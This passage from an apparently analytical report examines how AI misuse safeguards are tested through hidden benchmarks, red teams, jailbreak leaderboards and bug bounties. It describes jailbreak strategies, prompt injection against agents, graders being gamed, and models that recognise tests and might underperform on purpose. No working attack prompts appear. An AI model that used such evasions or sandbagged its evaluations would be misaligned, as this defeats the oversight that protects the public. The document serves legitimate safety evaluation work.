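These advantages arose even though the Arena has no fixed hidden test set and visitors write new questions every day. A custodian of a safeguard test could create similar advantages by allowing some developers extra practice runs or letting them withdraw bad results. Singh and colleagues propose two rules that would also work for safeguard tests: publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions, and capping how many versions a company can test at once, for example at three.

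People who help write a hidden test may know some of what is in it. MLCommons now plans to accept prompts for AILuminate from volunteers at its member organisations, among others. Employees of Google and Meta helped develop the benchmark, and those companies' systems were among the first it tested. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, so it could leave out a volunteer's prompts when it tests the volunteer's employer.

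### Attacks that go out of date

A hidden test set becomes less useful over time, even if nothing leaks. Developers learn to block the attacks that were common when the set was written, and attackers move on to others. A set of jailbreaks from 2023 then mostly measures whether a safeguard stops older attacks, rather than the ones attackers use now.

Attacks are especially likely to become outdated because they can be specific to one model. In PRISM Eval's preliminary work for AILuminate, techniques that succeeded against one system were often less effective against others. Attacks collected against last year's models may therefore miss the weak points of this year's, even if no developer has seen the attacks.

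MLCommons plans to retire prompts when measurements show they are stale. It will use item response theory, the statistical method used for exams such as the SAT, to estimate how difficult each prompt is and how well it separates safer systems from less safe ones. After each change, it will check that the set still covers all 12 kinds of hazard and ask for new prompts to fill any gaps.

This is sensible for a benchmark that compares systems, but less so for a test of safeguards. A prompt that every system refuses no longer helps compare them, yet real attackers may still try it, and a later version of a system could start answering it. A custodian could keep some retired prompts in a separate test to check whether old failures return. Rotation also makes scores from different years hard to compare unless the custodian runs the old and new prompts on some of the same systems.

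MLCommons cites a framework called BenchRisk, which gave 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity and gave AILuminate 75. The low median is believable, but AILuminate's score deserves some caution. The AILuminate paper includes what seems to be an early version of BenchRisk's questionnaire, so AILuminate's designers probably knew the criteria.

### When the model recognises the test

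Secrecy keeps the prompts from the developer's staff, but the model still has to process them, even in Google's enclave. It may recognise prompts that look like tests and respond differently than it would to a real user.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about whether a record came from a test. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified records from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, as tests at least 90% of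 the time, whichever question it was asked.

The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what models do unprompted. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The results also depend on which model wrote the replies in a record. Every model that judged the records rated replies by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the user had asked for.

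Relying on a model to mention that it is being tested could be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI results on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have suggested that recognition was becoming rarer. The paper also cites several studies that link recognition to safer behaviour, and one in which the direction of the effect varied between models.

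For safeguards against misuse, a model's recognizing a test distorts the score only where the test differs from a real attack. If an attacker would send the same words in the same setting, the model will respond the same way because its input is the same. AILuminate's prompts are single messages, whereas a real attacker's request may come in the middle of a long conversation full of ordinary detail. If a model refuses the test prompts partly because they look artificial, the measured attack success rate will be too low. This problem is much smaller for red-teamers who use the ordinary product and write like real attackers.

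Test recognition matters less for separate classifiers, which score text for harm, because there is no evident reason they would score a test differently. They can still learn to associate the typical style of test prompts with harm, but that is ordinary overfitting. A developer also can't dismiss a successful attack on the grounds that the model recognized the test. If a model gives dangerous help because a request looks like a test, an attacker can get the same help by making a request look like one. In some of AILuminate's prompts, the user already does something similar by claiming to be an AI safety researcher.

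Test recognition may be most serious in tests of what a model can do with its safeguards removed. A model that recognised such a test and deliberately did badly would make the whole system look less dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues mention this possibility, but their experiment measures only whether models can recognise tests, not whether they then underperform on purpose.

A custodian can at least measure the problem with software by Li and colleagues, which works with any test written for Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework. The custodian could then publish a recognition figure next to each safety score. Measuring recognition means showing the model the prompts again, so it would be wise to use only a sample.

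### Publishing tests or keeping them secret

Publishing prompts lets other people check a test. Young published a few, so readers can dispute whether Young's prompts are really harmful. Outsiders can't check AILuminate's official prompts this way, although they can look at the public part of the practice set.

Publishing sequestered prompts also lets every developer fix known weaknesses. If a custodian finds an attack that works on many systems and keeps it secret, all of those systems stay vulnerable. If the custodian tells one developer, only that developer's users benefit, and the prompt is no longer a fair test of that developer's safeguard. Once the prompt is published, it is no longer a fair test of any developer's safeguard, but small companies that could not afford to find the attack themselves can block it.

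The main argument for secrecy is that a safeguard's score on a published test soon reflects preparation for that test. Secrecy makes contamination much less likely, though prompts can still leak through the developer's servers. A session description for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, therefore goes too far when it argues that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if nobody ever releases the test. Truong and colleagues add an argument from economics. In several models of incentives, people who do not know exactly how an evaluator will score them spread their effort more widely instead of concentrating on what is measured. The result depends on the assumptions, and some models favour openness.

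A further reason to keep safeguard test sets secret is that attackers could use the working attacks in them. Young withheld the detailed templates of the new prompts to prevent misuse. Even the questions might reveal useful information if they are about biological weapons.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content secret and making its design public. The SAT's owner, for example, protects the questions but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST likewise suggests that evaluators share a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest hidden. When evaluators can't share records of the test, NIST recommends that they publish the configurations they ran and how they reviewed the results for cheating.

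This seems the best default for safeguards, but it prevents outsiders from checking how answers are marked, which may be the largest source of error in the score. Truong and colleagues count the marking rule as part of the secret content, and MLCommons likewise keeps its grader secret. A custodian could let a few independent reviewers examine the grader under a confidentiality agreement, or publish how often its marks match those of human experts on each kind of hazard.

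Publishing test prompts after a delay would let outsiders check old scores against them. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three open models of different origins reached 95% accuracy, or in June 2025, whichever came first. A custodian of attack prompts could likewise promise to release each retired batch once developers have had time to block the attacks that still work. The most dangerous prompts would have to stay secret, so the public would still depend on the custodian or on reviewers with special access to check scores based on them.

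## Red teams that took no part in development

A red team can change its attack after a refusal, whereas the attacks in a sequestered test set are fixed. A red team's findings are also better evidence if the developer has not already used that team to improve the safeguard. Calling a group a red team does not mean it took no part in development. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes a US executive order, since revoked, that described AI red-teaming as often taking place "in collaboration with developers of AI".

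### Four kinds of freshness

A red team can be new to a safeguard in its people, its attack ideas, its tools and its knowledge of earlier failures.

Red teamers who took no part in development bring different habits from the people whose attacks the developer trained on, and they have less reason to go easy on the product. They may still not try hard, since a contractor can get bored or own shares in the company. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer hires contractors who hold no equity in it, pays them a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and drops those who do much worse than the rest.

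An attack idea is fresh if it works by a mechanism the developer has not trained against. Even with fresh ideas, the red team's tools matter, because a program that writes or varies attacks tends to leave its own style on them. If the developer used the same program to make training data, they have already trained the safeguard on that style. A team that knows which attacks worked on the last version will probably start with those, which the developer has already tried to block.

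Suppose a company hires five outsiders who have never tested its products. They begin by reading the company's account of past failures, then collect jailbreaks from the same public sources the company used and run them with the same open-source software. If they find nothing, the company has some evidence that its own results were honest and repeatable, but it has learned little about how the safeguard would handle an unfamiliar attack.

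If the red team breaks in, it hardly matters that the attack was old. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red-teaming, Davies explains that its experts defeated one model in 10 minutes with a public attack they already knew. Knowing about earlier failures can also help a red team, because real attackers read about them and may find a variant that the repair missed. Clymer and colleagues want their red team to know at least as much as a real attacker would. A developer with enough money could brief half the team on earlier failures and give the other half no briefing.

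### Unfamiliar attacks in fingerprint contests

The clearest measurements of how much unfamiliar attacks matter come from tests of fingerprint scanners, which have to tell live fingers from fakes cast from materials such as gelatine, latex or wood glue. Since 2009 the University of Cagliari and Clarkson University have run LivDet, a contest held every two years. Entrants submit detection software, and the organisers test it on images the entrants have not seen. Neither university competes, to avoid a conflict of interest.

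The first three contests used much the same materials each time. Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, suggest that entrants may have begun to tune their software to those materials. In 2015 the organisers therefore added fakes made of materials that did not appear in the training images. Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues (2016), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series*, report how three of the best entries did on each of four scanners when set to reject 1% of live fingers. The averages were:

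| Scanner | Missed fakes, known materials | Missed fakes, new materials |
|---|---|---|
| Crossmatch | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| Biometrika | 21.4% | 32.4% |
| Green Bit | 42.2% | 50.8% |
| Digital Persona | 48.7% | 53.8% |

Fakes made from new materials were harder to detect on every scanner, but Ghiani and colleagues found the size of the drop in accuracy unpredictable. It also varied between entries. On the Crossmatch scanner, two entries missed 1.9% and 2.5% of the fakes made from known materials, but 3.7% and 14.5% of those made from new ones. A test limited to known materials would have rated the two entries almost equal.

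Chugh and Jain (2018), in *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, ran a more controlled test. They trained a detector twelve times, each time leaving out one of twelve materials used to make fake fingers, then tested it on that material. When set to reject 0.2% of live fingers, the detector caught 75.2% of fakes made from the missing material, compared with 97.2% when it had trained on all twelve. The fakes came from the same collection in both cases, so the test separates the effect of an unfamiliar material from the effect of a better attacker. The re-tests of AI safeguards do not separate the two.

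The detector caught only 55% of gelatine fakes when gelatine was left out of the training set, but it caught 97% of fakes made from a product called Dragon Skin when that was left out. Dragon Skin resembles silicone, which was still in the training set. An attack with a new name can likewise be easy to stop if the safeguard was developed using a similar one.

From 2017 the organisers used entirely different materials for training and testing. In 2021 the three best entries missed 27% of fakes on average, up from under 5% in 2019. Micheletto and colleagues attribute the rise to a new way of making fakes and a training set without any glue-like materials. The average was 17% for conventionally made fakes alone. The entries also rejected fewer live fingers (1.1%, down from 4.2%), so more lenient settings may account for part of the rise.

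The organisers have since withheld even more. *LivDet2023* (2023) reports that entrants received only genuine fingerprints for training that year. In 2025 they received no training data, and the University of Cagliari keeps that year's test data offline and does not plan to share it. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading entry missed about 7% of conventional fakes but 46% to 49% of those made by the method introduced in 2021. Its developers had trained it partly on data from the 2021 contest, so the method was not entirely new to them, yet it still often worked four years after it was published.

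LivDet's organisers do not rework a fake after a detector catches it, so their tests are static. In 2025 they did alter some images to fool a detector of their own. For one material, one entry missed 79% of the altered fakes, up from 49% without the alterations, while another missed 1%, down from 17%. An attack developed against a substitute may not work against the actual safeguard, so an adaptive test has to use the safeguard itself.

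### From the freeze to the report

Each decision about how to run a red-team engagement changes what the result means. Breaking a safeguard despite tight restrictions is strong evidence against it, because real attackers may have more time and better access. If the team fails to break the safeguard, that is stronger evidence that it works when the team had every advantage.

The developer first freezes the system, but a strict freeze leaves out one safeguard, the repairs a developer makes after noticing an attack. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer makes repairs every 24 hours, or during the test after every three successful requests if that comes sooner. Without the three-request rule, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before a repair, while a novice planning real harm would benefit from only a few answers a day. Allowing repairs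 makes the test more realistic, but the result depends partly on how quickly the developer reacts. A developer who wants credit for repairs should at least freeze the repair procedure.

The next decision is how much access to give the red team. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who see only a system's answers, those who also see the probabilities behind the answers, and those who can inspect the whole model. Giving the team an ordinary account is the right way to test what a stranger could do with the product. Deeper access makes weaknesses easier to find, so a team's failure is more reassuring if it had that access, but a stranger may be unable to repeat an attack that depends on it.

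Account bans complicate these tests because red-teamers who are really banned spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling red-teamers when the company would have banned them and adding a penalty to their recorded time. A separate red team helps set the penalty by trying to get past the company's identity checks.

Test organizers also have to decide how much to tell red-teamers about the correct answers to forbidden questions. In the harshest set-up, red-teamers don't know the answers and lose points for submitting wrong ones, much as a real attacker would lose time by acting on bad information. A milder version lets them submit an answer every five minutes without penalty. The most generous option is to give them the answers, so they can see at once where the model went wrong. The rules then have to stop them from putting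 the answer in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. If red-teamers can't get the model to produce answers they already have, attackers who don't have those answers are unlikely to do better.

The time limit alone can determine whether a red team finds a jailbreak. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, compared with about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. With a one-hour limit, the team would have found no jailbreak for biological misuse.

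Researchers disagree about whether such delays count as security. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. Clymer and colleagues treat delay as the main benefit of a safeguard, since a novice may give up. Their view seems better suited to safeguards against isolated novices, but it depends on each attacker having to find their own jailbreak, and one person can publish a universal jailbreak that saves everyone else the time. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team working after release and let it search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets.

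The criterion for success can also be too strict or too loose. A rule that counts only complete answers to every request will miss a jailbreak that gives attackers most of what they need, and a loose rule may count generic text that helps nobody. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an unguarded model's answer. They let red-teamers choose the order of the requests, which favors the red team because a real attacker may need the answers in a particular order.

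Someone outside the red team should grade the answers, particularly if the team earns a bonus for each success. A developer that grades them has an incentive to undercount successes. UK AISI recommends using third parties either to gather evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered, and they would be well suited to grading. A grader who checks technical accuracy will report fewer jailbreaks than one who checks only whether the model complied.

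The final report can range from a one-line verdict to a full record of the attempts. "No jailbreak found" is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours the red team spent, what access it had and what counted as a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues want a curve for each red-teamer showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

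FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, launched a public ranking of safeguards in July 2026, based on tests in late June and mid-July. For these tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the other 44 disguise it, add to it or follow it up. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Both sets covered the 23 request blocks about evenly, so the red-teamer could not concentrate on a favourite.

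The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technically specific and did not mention any harmful purpose, and half were openly harmful. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area, which took 60,000 attempts per model, and kept it in any area where it succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per area, again requiring success on at least half, and then tried those that passed on all 72. If results are independent, an attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out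 of eight, so the screen should have lost few universal jailbreaks. However, the automated graders missed some real successes.

The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer found 385 and 231 with half as many tries. The share of attacks that were universal was 6.3% for the random combinations and 77% for the red-teamer's on Grok 4.5, and 1.8% and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set included any universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for either model would cost at least $14,000.

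This comparison nearly isolates the effect of skill, because only the method of choosing from the toolkit changed. Skill greatly increased the number of successes on the two models where random choice had found some, but made no difference on the two where it had found none. This suggests that hiring more skilled people may add little if they are limited to a toolkit the developer has already learned to block.

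The red-teamer's attacks also succeeded most often against much the same combinations of model and area as the random ones. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five areas, the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the red-teamer exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new ones. That is plausible, but ten averages are a coarse measure, and the red-teamer, limited to the same 67 blocks, had little chance of finding a different kind of weakness.

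The leaderboard's testers were only partly fresh. They were independent of the developers and built their own software for combining attacks, but they had red-teamed leading models before and their ideas were mostly familiar. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI compiled public jailbreaks and added a few of its own. It generally adapted the public ones instead of copying them, because companies patch widely shared prompts.

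Timm and colleagues ran most models at high reasoning levels, which usually make a model harder to jailbreak. This makes the successes against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more convincing. It makes the failure to find universal jailbreaks for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, less convincing, because an attacker could choose an easier setting. The same result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers ran the first stage at a medium level.

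The most important limitation is that all 1,500 attacks were static. Some included follow-up messages, but their wording was fixed in advance. Even the red-teamer chose combinations from general experience and did not tailor them to any model. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but acknowledged that such attacks can work particularly well against the strongest safeguards.

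The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated defences whose reported attack success was near zero, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weak evidence of how those models would do against a persistent attacker. FAR.AI calls its bar a minimal standard and says that meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model". Failing it is much more informative, because it means recombining mostly public techniques is enough to break the safeguard.

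### Results that depend on the red team

One objection to red-teaming is that it is not standardised. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants in a CSET workshop acknowledged that the lack of best practices caused confusion.

Results also depend on who does the testing. Suppose one in ten qualified red-teamers could break a certain safeguard in the time allowed. A team of three would have a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and a team of 20 an 88% chance. Two teams of three that put equal effort into testing the safeguard would reach opposite conclusions about 40% of the time.

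But real attackers vary too, so differences between testers can be useful information. In 2017, LivDet's organisers had both skilled and novice forgers make fakes. One material was very easy for detectors to recognise that year but only about average in 2019, although the training materials were the same. Micheletto and colleagues think this was partly due to the novices' work and partly to an overlap in 2017 between the people in the training and test images. Experts also found universal jailbreaks for one of Anthropic's AI safeguards that participants in a bug bounty had failed to break. A developer mainly worried about novices needs to know about such differences between testers.

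Variation between testers is informative only if they describe who they are and report results for each person. A single figure for a whole team mixes the strength of the safeguard with the skill of the team. Results from FAR.AI's one red-teamer are enough to show that skill matters, but not how much a second expert's results would have differed. Professional red-teamers are also not a random sample of attackers. Clymer and colleagues hire people more skilled than the novices they are worried about, so that the test is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

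Standardising the attacks would bring back the original problem, because developers would tune their safeguards to them. Standardising how testers describe their access, time, success criterion and grading makes more sense. UK AISI has published a template of questions for developers with a similar aim. A fixed set of attacks like FAR.AI's is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, as long as someone also carries out open-ended attacks.

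Hours of expert work are hard to compare across years, even when they are well documented. Davies says that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress, so seven hours of expert work may be a stronger attack now than it was a year ago. A red team could check this by attacking an older system as well as the new one, preferably with people who have never broken the older one.

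## Public jailbreak challenges and bug bounties

A company that hires a red team pays for its time even if the team finds nothing. With a bug bounty, the company pays only for results, so it can offer one prize to hundreds of people with different approaches and see whether any of them gets past the safeguards. But it has less control than with a hired team, because it can decide who may enter and what counts as a win but can't make skilled attackers take part or keep trying.

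### What the rules decide

Most organisers of jailbreak bounties write a list of five to ten forbidden questions and ask for one jailbreak that gets the system to answer all of them. The choice of questions strongly affects the result. Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in the full *Constitutional Classifiers* paper that more than 30 submissions got a passing answer to the easiest question and only four to the hardest. Anthropic also had to pick questions it could safely show to outsiders, so the bounty may not have covered the most dangerous ones.

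The rules also have to define what counts as an answer. In this bounty, a language model marked each answer against a checklist, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the average of an unguarded model. The most successful participants learned to satisfy the checklist instead of the question, either by asking for something vaguer or by getting very long answers that covered enough points. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested, and concluded that participants had attacked the marking because it was weaker than the classifiers. That is plausible, but it also means participants spent some of their hours fooling the grader, so the total hours overstate how hard they tested the safeguard.

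Prizes can rise with the number of questions answered, or go to the first person who answers them all. A single prize is cheaper, but once someone wins it, everyone else has little reason to continue, and the company may learn of only one weakness.

Entry rules, time limits and disclosure terms also vary. Open challenges admit anyone and usually last a few weeks at most, while private bounties admit only applicants the company has vetted. Standing programmes, which may be open or private, have no end date and usually move on to each new model. Disclosure terms range from publishing the results and winners' names to a non-disclosure agreement covering everything participants see and find.

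### Anthropic's first bounty and its public demo

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards, with applications due by August 16, 2024. About 800 people applied. One of Anthropic's models scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company invited 405 people. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

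Anthropic usually says the effort took over 3,000 hours, which is the low end of its estimate. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported, so the estimate will be too high if participants exaggerated their hours.

Participants sent in 113 reports, 85 of them valid. None answered all ten questions at the half-score standard, but nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

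The result was good, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. A safeguard that blocks so many requests will also block many jailbreaks.

One report also appeared to succeed completely. A software bug had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but an attacker would still get the answers. The finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore applies only to the classifiers, not to the whole system that participants attacked.

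In February 2025, Anthropic put a redesigned version of its Constitutional Classifiers online for a week and let anyone attack it. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told participants at once whether they had passed. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

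Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline one, which involved feeding the model parts of its previous answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It added prizes for the other two and paid $55,000 in all.

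The two tests involved broadly similar amounts of work and had opposite outcomes. The redesigned classifiers may have been easier to beat because they refused far less, but the demo also covered a narrower subject, was open to anyone and gave instant feedback. Participants in the earlier bounty mostly got one submission and one retry per report. It isn't clear from the results which of these differences mattered. The closing date can also change the outcome. If Anthropic had ended the demo after five days, it would have reported that nobody got through.

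### Four later systems and a footnote

Anthropic opened another private bounty in May 2025, with a top prize of $25,000. The test ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about a week, and participants then moved on to the safeguards of the new Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025).

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published bounty results for four systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. A jailbreak again counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions.

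| System | Serious jailbreaks | Queries | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 queries | Time to find, as reported by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
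| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 33 hours on average |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 30 hours |

The rates are only roughly comparable. Before testing the third system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their checklists, and moved more of the prize money to universal jailbreaks. The new questions may have been harder or easier, but the extra help and money should have made success more likely. The query counts also leave out participants who had 5% or less of their queries refused by the classifiers, because some people may have used the free access for other purposes.

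Outside experts broke the third system with considerable effort and automated tools, although the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. This is the paper's most informative result, but it appears only in a footnote. The paper does not identify the experts, but its acknowledgements thank UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

Participants in this system's bounty sent 569,000 queries and found five serious jailbreaks, so some of them were clearly capable. They still missed weaknesses that were present throughout the bounty. Automated tools may have let the experts try many more variations than a person could, or steady pay may have let them continue long after a bounty hunter would have given up. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the experts' hours or level of access, so we cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

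The standard for success also changed. For the first two systems, the paper counts jailbreaks that answered all eight questions in half as much detail as an unguarded model. For the third, it reports only that no jailbreak answered all eight in detail similar to an unguarded model's. The third system's bounty could therefore have produced a jailbreak that would have counted as universal for the first two.

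Anthropic put the fourth system into production. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak for it, even at the half-detail standard, after an estimated 1,736 hours. But participants sent it only about a third as many queries as they had sent the third system, and the paper gives no results from outside experts. The fourth system may well be stronger than the third, but even if it were equally weak, a bounty of this size would turn up at most one serious jailbreak about half the time.

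### OpenAI's bounties

In July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven large AI developers with a bounty for universal jailbreaks, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems.

OpenAI has since run several private bounties on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) gives the rules for one that opened for applications in April. Participants had to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The bounty covered only the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications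 confidential.

On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a standing private programme that started with GPT-5.6 and would move on to later models. It raised the reward to $50,000 and began accepting applications at any time, but participants still sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement gives no results from the GPT-5.5 round, which was still running, and the higher reward is hard to interpret. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won, because someone had and it wanted more reports, or because jailbreaking the newer model would take longer.

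OpenAI also launched a public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, in March (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that hijack an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as browsing or sending email), leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around account restrictions. Quinn reports for the technology news site DIGIT that it pays up to $7,500. The programme excludes jailbreaks and refers people interested in them to the private campaigns, so only vetted people who agree to secrecy can earn money by jailbreaking the biology safeguards.

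### Open competitions on AI agents

The largest open competitions have tested whether agents follow their operators' rules, rather than whether they withhold information about weapons. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. For example, they tried to make agents leak private records or buy things the rules forbade. The organisers hid the models' names, and an automated judge assessed the attacks. Participants could appeal to human experts from the government institutes that coordinated the judging.

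Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when the attacker planted instructions in material the agent would read. Every model broke its rules in every kind of scenario. A small group of testers could not have produced so many successful attacks in a month. The organisers used 4,700 of them to build a benchmark.

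*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller follow-up that covered only planted instructions. To succeed, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates probably overstate the danger to ordinary users, because participants could read the agent's whole conversation before attacking, and the organisers turned off reasoning in most of the models.

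For every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants were still finding successful attacks when the contest ended, so the totals reflect how long it lasted more than how many weaknesses the models had.

Anyone could enter this contest, but access to the attacks was limited. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on models whose weights are public, and the British and American institutes received everything. The public got the full statistics but only 95 attacks, all on an openly available model from Alibaba, and none of them worked on any company's closed model.

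Gray Swan held six rounds of the contest between late 2025 and August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A larger one, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, began in October with $300,000 in prizes.

### What an attacker can expect to earn

Bounties pay the average participant badly. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first bounty, including a small amount for answering surveys. That is about $20 an hour using the mean estimate of the time spent, or between $13 and $29 across the estimate's interval. The public demo paid about $15 an hour. For the fourth system in the table, even a full prize of $35,000 would have come to only $20 per hour of participants' time. The two agent competitions each paid about $86 per participant.

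Winners do much better. Someone who found a universal jailbreak in 27 hours and won $25,000 would have earned over $900 an hour, and even at 100 hours the rate would be $250. But nobody knows in advance that they will win. For a prize P, a chance of winning p and h hours of work, the expected pay is

expected pay per hour = p × P / h

Suppose a skilled attacker can earn $150 an hour from ordinary security work and would spend 40 hours on a bounty with a $35,000 prize. The bounty pays better than that work only if the chance of winning is above 17%. At 10% it pays about $88 an hour on average, and at 2% less than $18. If only the first winner gets the prize, the attacker's chance also falls as more capable people enter.

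FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000. If an attempt at OpenAI's challenge cost the same, an attacker would have needed a 56% chance of winning to break even on the old $25,000 prize, and would need a 28% chance on the new one. This is only a rough guide, because the two tests define success differently and $14,000 is a minimum, but it suggests the increase was large enough to change some people's decisions.

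Skilled people also have other bounties to choose from. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in its software and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses. In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel offered between $25,000 and $50,000 for each critical flaw in the system that isolates its customers' AI agents, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026). Participants who found only minor flaws could still earn at least $1,000. Neither company publishes how long such flaws take to find, so hourly pay can't be compared well. But OpenAI's top reward for breaking into its software is more than three times its reward for a universal jailbreak on biology.

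People take part for reasons besides prize money. They attacked Anthropic's demo for two days before the company offered any prize, and Gray Swan invites its best performers to do paid testing. Low pay probably affects who takes part, and how long they persist, more than how many people sign up. Hobbyists may be happy to spend a weekend on a puzzle, but a professional with automated tools has to give up paid work to do so.

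### How a weak safeguard can survive a bounty

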